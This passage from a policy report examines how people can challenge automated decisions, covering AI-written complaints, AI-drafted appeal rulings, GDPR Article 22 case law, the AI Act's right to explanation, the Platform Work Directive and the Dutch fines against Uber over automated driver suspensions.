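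Users who lose can take some of these disputes to independent bodies that the Act created. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, has ruled for users by default when a platform did not send it the disputed content. This gives platforms a reason to cooperate, but it also means that some reversals are not evidence that the original decision was wrong.

### AI that writes complaints

Language models could help with what Felstiner and colleagues call claiming, because they can turn a worried person's account into a clear letter at no cost. Several groups now offer free AI tools for writing appeals against US insurance denials. The best evidence on whether such help works comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator that forwards them to banks and other financial firms.

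In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or heavily edited about 18% of the text in these complaints by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with less formal education (19.9%, against 17.4% elsewhere). This comparison is between areas, not individuals, but it runs against the usual pattern in which educated people benefit first from a new technology.

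Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million complaints to the same regulator in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*. Consumers whose complaints showed signs of AI writing were more likely to obtain relief from the firm. People who use AI may differ from others in ways that help them obtain relief, so the researchers also ran experiments, which supported the idea that AI makes complaints clearer and more persuasive.

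A clearer complaint can help a firm find a mistake, but a more persuasive one may win relief for someone the firm has not wronged. The study measured how often consumers obtained relief, so it cannot show how often that relief was deserved.

Complaints that are easy to produce can also overwhelm the people who have to read them. Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal claims, has linked a steep rise in its caseload to generative AI. Other causes are hard to rule out, because a weak job market also leads to dismissals and a tribunal cannot always tell which applications AI wrote.

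More complaints may lead to less redress if the staff who handle them do not increase too. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 complaints a year and receives exactly that number, 400 of them justified. If it makes no mistakes, it puts 400 grievances right. Suppose AI then doubles the number of complaints to 2,000, of which 600 are justified. The office still decides only 1,000, and if it takes them in random order, it puts about 300 right that year, 100 fewer than before. To get back to 400, it would need a third more capacity or a quick way to find the complaints that a single document could settle.

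### AI that decides appeals

Institutions may respond to the large number of complaints and appeals with AI of their own. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency arranged for Google to supply a system that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a ruling, which a human referee then checks. Officials expected it to reduce hours of work to minutes. People waiting for unemployment benefits would welcome a faster ruling.

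The experiments on automation bias suggest that a referee may approve a fluent draft without working out why the claimant should win or lose. A claimant could then attend a hearing with a human and still receive a decision that no human had really considered. Testing referees on practice cases with known errors, as suggested earlier for reviewers, would show how often they miss a mistake.

The American Arbitration Association went further in November 2025 by introducing an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews its draft and issues the final award. Construction firms choose this procedure and can usually afford lawyers, so their satisfaction with it would not show that it suits an 85-year-old whose funding level an algorithm has set too low. If the department that set her funding level also supplied the software used to decide her appeal,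 the two systems could share a flaw that led the second to confirm the first's mistakes.

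## Legal rights to challenge automated decisions, and their enforcement

An institution that offers appeals voluntarily can slow, automate or withdraw them. A legal right is harder to take away, because a regulator or court can penalise an institution that ignores it. The European Union's current rules on automated decisions have applied since May 2018, long enough to assess what people have obtained from them.

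### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 deals with automated decisions in four paragraphs:

1. A person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is the regulation's own example.
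2. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented.
3. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.
4. The organisation may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, except under narrow conditions.

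Other articles support these rights by allowing people to ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, obtain the data an organisation holds on them, have mistakes corrected and claim compensation for damage.

Suppose Aisha, the applicant whose bank wrongly counted a car loan she had repaid, lived in the EU. She could use her right to see her data to find the false entry, and her right to correct it to have the entry removed. Neither right would oblige the bank to reconsider her mortgage application, so she would also need the right to contest the refusal. The bank would normally have a month to respond. The GDPR does not specify who must review her case, what she has to prove, or whether the refusal stands during the review.

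In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The draft lists the conditions under which an organisation may automate a decision, and adds that automating a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a lender to justify full automation, though the third paragraph would stay. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the 2018 wording remains in force.

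### Two rulings on credit scores

Lenders often buy a score from a credit agency and make the final decision themselves. An applicant who is refused could then have trouble challenging either company, because the lender does not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency can say that it never refused the loan. The EU's Court of Justice resolved much of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

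The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects, which matters for people who never form a grievance. The ruling did not ban credit scores, because an agency or lender may still qualify for an exception. It is also unclear how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

In the second case, an Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because software from Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The company refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets among other reasons. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to an explanation. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the central requirement that the company explain the "procedure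 and principles" behind the actual result in clear language. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

The Court added that a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. As Aisha's case shows, such a statement can be true and still hide the mistake. The ruling is therefore most useful to someone who also obtains her own data.

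It was also slow. An Austrian federal court decided in 2019 that the company owed the woman an explanation, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what that explanation should contain.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a human makes a real contribution to the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions this excludes. It applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on output from certain "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for benefits or job applications. If the affected person thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it.

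The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. According to BEUC, if software refuses an application without human involvement, the applicant would normally rely on the GDPR. If an official refuses it after reading a risk score, the applicant would be more likely to need Article 86.

Article 86 offers only an explanation, with no right to have a human reconsider the decision. A person who finds a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. The authority can act against the system but has no duty to reopen the person's case. BEUC wants official guidelines to link the explanation to this complaint, and to encourage organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked.

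It is unclear whether people can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so an applicant could argue that the right already exists. A bank could reply that the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so no system has that status before December 2027. The applicant's reading fits the structure of the Act, but the bank's reply is serious enough that people cannot be sure of getting an explanation under Article 86 until a court decides.

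### Who may suspend a platform worker

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives stronger rights to people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, including changing or abandoning the software if necessary.

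Those who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These rules meet several of Wagner's conditions for genuine human judgement. Unlike Article 22, they also combine redress for the individual with correction of the system itself.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that suggests why such a review might be useful. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or about 15 in every 100 respondents, said they were later cleared. Workers with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer, so the true figure could be lower.

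The EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments had to pass by 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the opportunity to weaken existing labour law.

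While Germany delays implementing the directive, a courier in Berlin cannot simply rely on it against a private company, because an unimplemented directive does not bind private parties. The courier can still rely on Article 22. The EU can also take Germany to court over the delay, as it did over a whistle-blower protection law that Germany implemented late. The court fined Germany €34 million in that case in 2025, but workers would receive none of the money from a fine over this directive.

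### Uber and the French drivers

Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, sometimes for 60 to 70 hours a week, and says he made less than €6 an hour. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* reports that he asked Uber for all the data it held on him, hoping to learn how the app allocated work. He says Uber refused or sent only part of it. In 2019 he helped organise protests across France, and Uber disconnected him without giving a reason. He suspected that an algorithm had disconnected him but could not prove it without the data, so he went to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL.

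In 2020 a French human-rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL for more than 170 drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority took charge. It opened an investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The complaint also concerned how Uber informed drivers and where it sent their data. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three fines that followed:

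| Date of decision | What Uber did wrong, according to the Dutch authority | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | Did not properly inform drivers about their data | €10 million |
| 22 July 2024 | Sent drivers' data outside the EU unlawfully | €290 million |
| 17 August 2026 | Deactivated drivers by software alone and did not properly tell them about it | €824.99 million |

Only the third decision, which the authority announced on 21 August, concerns automated decisions. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the board of EU data protection regulators, reports 171 complainants and dates the events to between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud, such as apparent detours to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and removed them permanently if their ratings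 stayed low. The authority found that no human took part in these decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports Uber's claims that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivation, and that its policies include human review and a way to object. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and the courts have not yet given a final ruling.

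The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. But the fine does not depend on how much the drivers lost. The GDPR caps fines at 4% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, which for Uber was about €44.5 billion in 2025. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine was about 1.85% of that turnover, or 46% of the maximum. A fine on this scale is meant to change how large companies behave, and the authority says Uber has stopped the violations.

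The drivers have received very little. The fine, if it survives the appeal, goes to the Dutch state. The CNIL informed the complainants of the outcome, but neither its announcement nor the EDPB summary mentions a payment or a restored account. A driver suspended in 2018 waited eight years for a ruling that the method was unlawful, about six of them after the complaint.

PersonalData.IO, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A collective claim makes sense because a driver who normally clears €80 a day and lost five days' work is owed €400, less than a lawyer would charge to look into the case. Civil claims in France and the Netherlands usually expire after five years, so drivers who waited for the regulator may have to show that the time limit was paused.

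The drivers will also need to prove more than the regulator did. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR entitles people to compensation only if it caused them damage. Suppose the software suspended two drivers, one who had cheated passengers and one who had followed a road diversion. Uber treated both unlawfully, but a careful reviewer would have suspended the first driver anyway. The regulator decided that a human should have looked at these cases but did not decide which drivers were innocent, so the most important part of the second driver's grievance is unresolved.

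A few drivers from Britain and Portugal went directly to the Dutch courts instead, and had more success. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's staff had taken part in the decisions to dismiss the drivers for fraud. In April 2023 the court of appeal found that this involvement was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions. Six months later a judge ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying, which under Dutch law go to the claimants. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* lists the case among the organisation's successes. A union and a specialist organisation supported these drivers, so their result does not show what a driver acting alone could achieve.

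Worker Info Exchange is now bringing a collective claim about how Uber's software sets pay. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) reported the launch of such an action in September. A claim about pay may be harder to win than one about dismissal, because a driver knows when an account stops working but cannot easily tell that a fare was too low.

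### Britain, Australia and the United States

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions are all now in force. The new rules reverse the default by generally allowing an organisation to automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means.

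Under these rules, Uber could probably have used software to suspend drivers, as long as it told them and gave them a real way to object. A driver who objects has much the same rights as in the EU, but people who don't object have less protection, because the EU's prohibition was supposed to protect them whether or not they objected.

The value of human review depends largely on whether the reviewer can change the decision. *Human review*, guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, asks for reviewers with enough knowledge, authority, independence and time, and for a log of every override. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether they notice. This resembles using practice appeals to measure how often reviewers correct wrong decisions, but the guidance lists it as an option rather than something the regulator expects.

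Australia has no general right to contest an automated decision. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, and the government consulted on one in 2024. The Attorney-General is to lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A narrower rule will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, the kinds of significant decisions they make with software. Income averaging would have given Ben a false debt. He could learn from such a policy that the department used software, but not how it had calculated his debt.

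The United States has separate rules for different kinds of decision. The Constitution requires due process before the government takes away a benefit, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a hearing before their payments stop. Claimants in Michigan and Arkansas won on the same principle without any law about AI. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office also told federal agencies to offer human review and appeals, where appropriate, to people harmed by high-impact AI, but the memorandum does not give anyone a right to sue.

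Rights to challenge a private company's decision depend on the industry. Lenders must give a refused applicant the main specific reasons, however complicated their model is. If they used a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute its contents. These rules date from the 1970s and serve applicants fairly well because they apply whether a person or a program made the decision, but they do not oblige the lender to reconsider.

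From January 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy law must give notice before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. They must also usually let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The rules do not apply to government agencies. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included a right of appeal, but postponed it the following year, before it took effect.

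| Rule | When it applies | What the person can demand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions without real human involvement | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| EU, AI Act Article 86 | Significant decisions based on listed high-risk systems, even if a human decides | An explanation | Starting date open to dispute |
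| EU, Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through apps | A human decision on suspension, reasons, review, and correction or compensation | Four countries met the deadline |
| UK rules replacing Article 22 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force |
| Australian Privacy Act | Significant decisions that software makes or substantially supports | A general description in the privacy policy | Starts on 10 December |
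| US credit laws | Refusals of credit, however the lender decides | Main reasons, the credit report and correction of errors in it | In force |
| California privacy rules | Significant business decisions without real human involvement | Notice, information, and usually an opt-out or human appeal | Duties begin in January 2027 |

### The case for a right to contest

When Kaminski and Urban wrote *The Right to Contest AI* in 2021, American proposals for regulating AI mostly relied on audits and impact assessments of whole systems. They argue that people also need an individual right to contest decisions, including those made by private companies. Being able to challenge a decision with serious effects is a basic part of the rule of law, and they see no reason for it to depend on whether a person or a program made the decision. They think the usual reasons for due process, such as preventing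 errors and treating people with dignity, also apply to automated decisions.

They also ask what form the right should take, since a company that makes millions of decisions cannot hold a trial for each one. They compare four existing systems by whether the law fixes the procedure in detail or leaves it open, and whether it also gives the person a right to a particular outcome.

| | Procedure left open | Procedure fixed in detail |
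|---|---|---|
| **No right to a particular outcome** | GDPR Article 22 | US rules on removing online material for copyright reasons |
| **A right to a particular outcome as well** | The EU "right to be forgotten", under which people can have search results about them removed | US rules on credit card billing errors |

Under US law, a cardholder who disputes a charge has 60 days to write to the bank, which must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within 90. Until then, the bank may not collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue. The law also defines billing errors and limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. If European law had protected Uber's drivers similarly, they might have kept working while a reviewer checked whether they had really taken a detour. Uber would object that a dishonest driver could go on overcharging passengers,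 so a short suspension with pay might be a better compromise.

Copyright notices show that a precise procedure can still fail. A website that receives a notice normally removes the material at once. The user who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the site then restores the material within about two weeks unless the copyright owner sues. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, found that nearly 30% of the removal requests it examined were of doubtful validity, yet websites reported that users rarely sent counter-notices. Many users feared a lawsuit or did not understand the form. Contesting a removal was riskier for the user than sending the notice was for the company.

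Article 22 is the vaguest of the four, and it leaves the organisation whose decision is in dispute to design the procedure. The billing rules suggest that a useful right needs a deadline, protection while the dispute lasts and a definition of a mistake. Mistakes are easiest to define when they are factual. Congress could define a billing error fairly precisely, but no legislature could define as clearly when a job applicant has been wrongly ranked too low.

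*The Right to Contest AI* concerns challenges made after a decision. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper on law and ethics, distinguishes this from two other rights that governments have considered, which are to opt out of AI in favour of a human decision-maker and to exclude machines altogether from certain decisions. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version of these rights. However, governments can easily endorse a principle in ethics guidelines, and most of these declarations give a refused applicant no enforceable right.

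A right to opt out of an automated decision may protect applicants less than a right to appeal it. Suppose software wrongly refuses 5% of qualified applicants and human staff wrongly refuse 8%. A qualified applicant who opts out raises her risk of wrongful refusal from 5% to 8%. If she accepts the automated decision and can appeal to a reviewer who corrects 80% of wrong refusals, her risk falls to 1%. Opting out is better only if staff make fewer mistakes than the software about people like her. She also has to choose before she knows whether the software will wrongly refuse her.

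Excluding machines from decisions spares people from having to choose or object, but it also gives up whatever accuracy the software would have added. The Platform Work Directive takes a mild version of this approach by letting only humans decide on suspensions, though software may advise them. That makes sense where a mistake takes away someone's income overnight and a short delay does little harm, but it would be much harder to defend for millions of small credit decisions.

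### Where the rights fail

These rights can still apply when a human signs the decision, although critics often say they disappear. The Amsterdam court of appeal and the court in SCHUFA both looked at how decisions were made in practice rather than at the formal arrangement, so the loophole is smaller than the wording of Article 22 suggests. But the person challenging a decision still has to prove that the human contributed nothing, and the employer or bank holds the evidence. Courts can also disagree about the human's role, as the two Amsterdam courts did about staff at the same company.

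*The right to human decision* warns that hybrids of human and AI decision-makers will make it harder to distinguish human decisions from automated ones. An official might ask a language model to summarise a file, discuss the case with it and edit the refusal letter it drafts. It would be hard to say how much of that decision was human. US credit law avoids this problem by giving every refused applicant the same right to reasons, and Article 86 partly avoids it because it depends only on whether the organisation relied on the system. Rights that do not depend on who decided are likely to last longer as people and software work more closely together.

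Few people seem to use their rights to challenge automated decisions. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, by Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), found just over 70 relevant court rulings, regulatory decisions and other official documents from across Europe after four years of the GDPR. This suggests that courts and regulators had seen only a tiny fraction of the automated decisions made about Europeans. The count does not measure how often people complained, because banks and employers may have settled many more objections privately.

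Regulators can act without a complaint, which partly makes up for this. In 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary €5 million over its treatment of delivery riders. The authority opened its investigation after learning that the company had sent an automatic message deactivating the account of a rider who had died in a road accident. He could not have contested the decision, and his case became known only because the press reported it.

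Critics also say that individual claims leave the faulty system in place. Robodebt supports this criticism, since the government could lose one case after another and continue the scheme. The Uber fine had the opposite result. The company changed its method, but the drivers remained uncompensated. Groups can sometimes challenge a system directly. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a program that searched for welfare fraud, after civil-rights organisations sued. In the same year a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software was discriminatory because it reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even through illness or a strike. Simet and Bacciarelli describe other cases against Glovo, Deliveroo and Uber, and argue that workers should not have to establish their rights "one lawsuit at a time".

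Passing a law does not remove the need for lawsuits. Article 22 had been in force for more than eight years when the Dutch authority fined Uber under it. The Platform Work Directive is the only one of these laws that requires a company both to correct a wrong suspension within two weeks and to fix the software that caused it. Uber's appeal will not test those duties, because it concerns older events and a different law. The first evidence of how well they work is more likely to come from Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, as riders and drivers who lose their accounts ask for a review and either return to work or get no reply.
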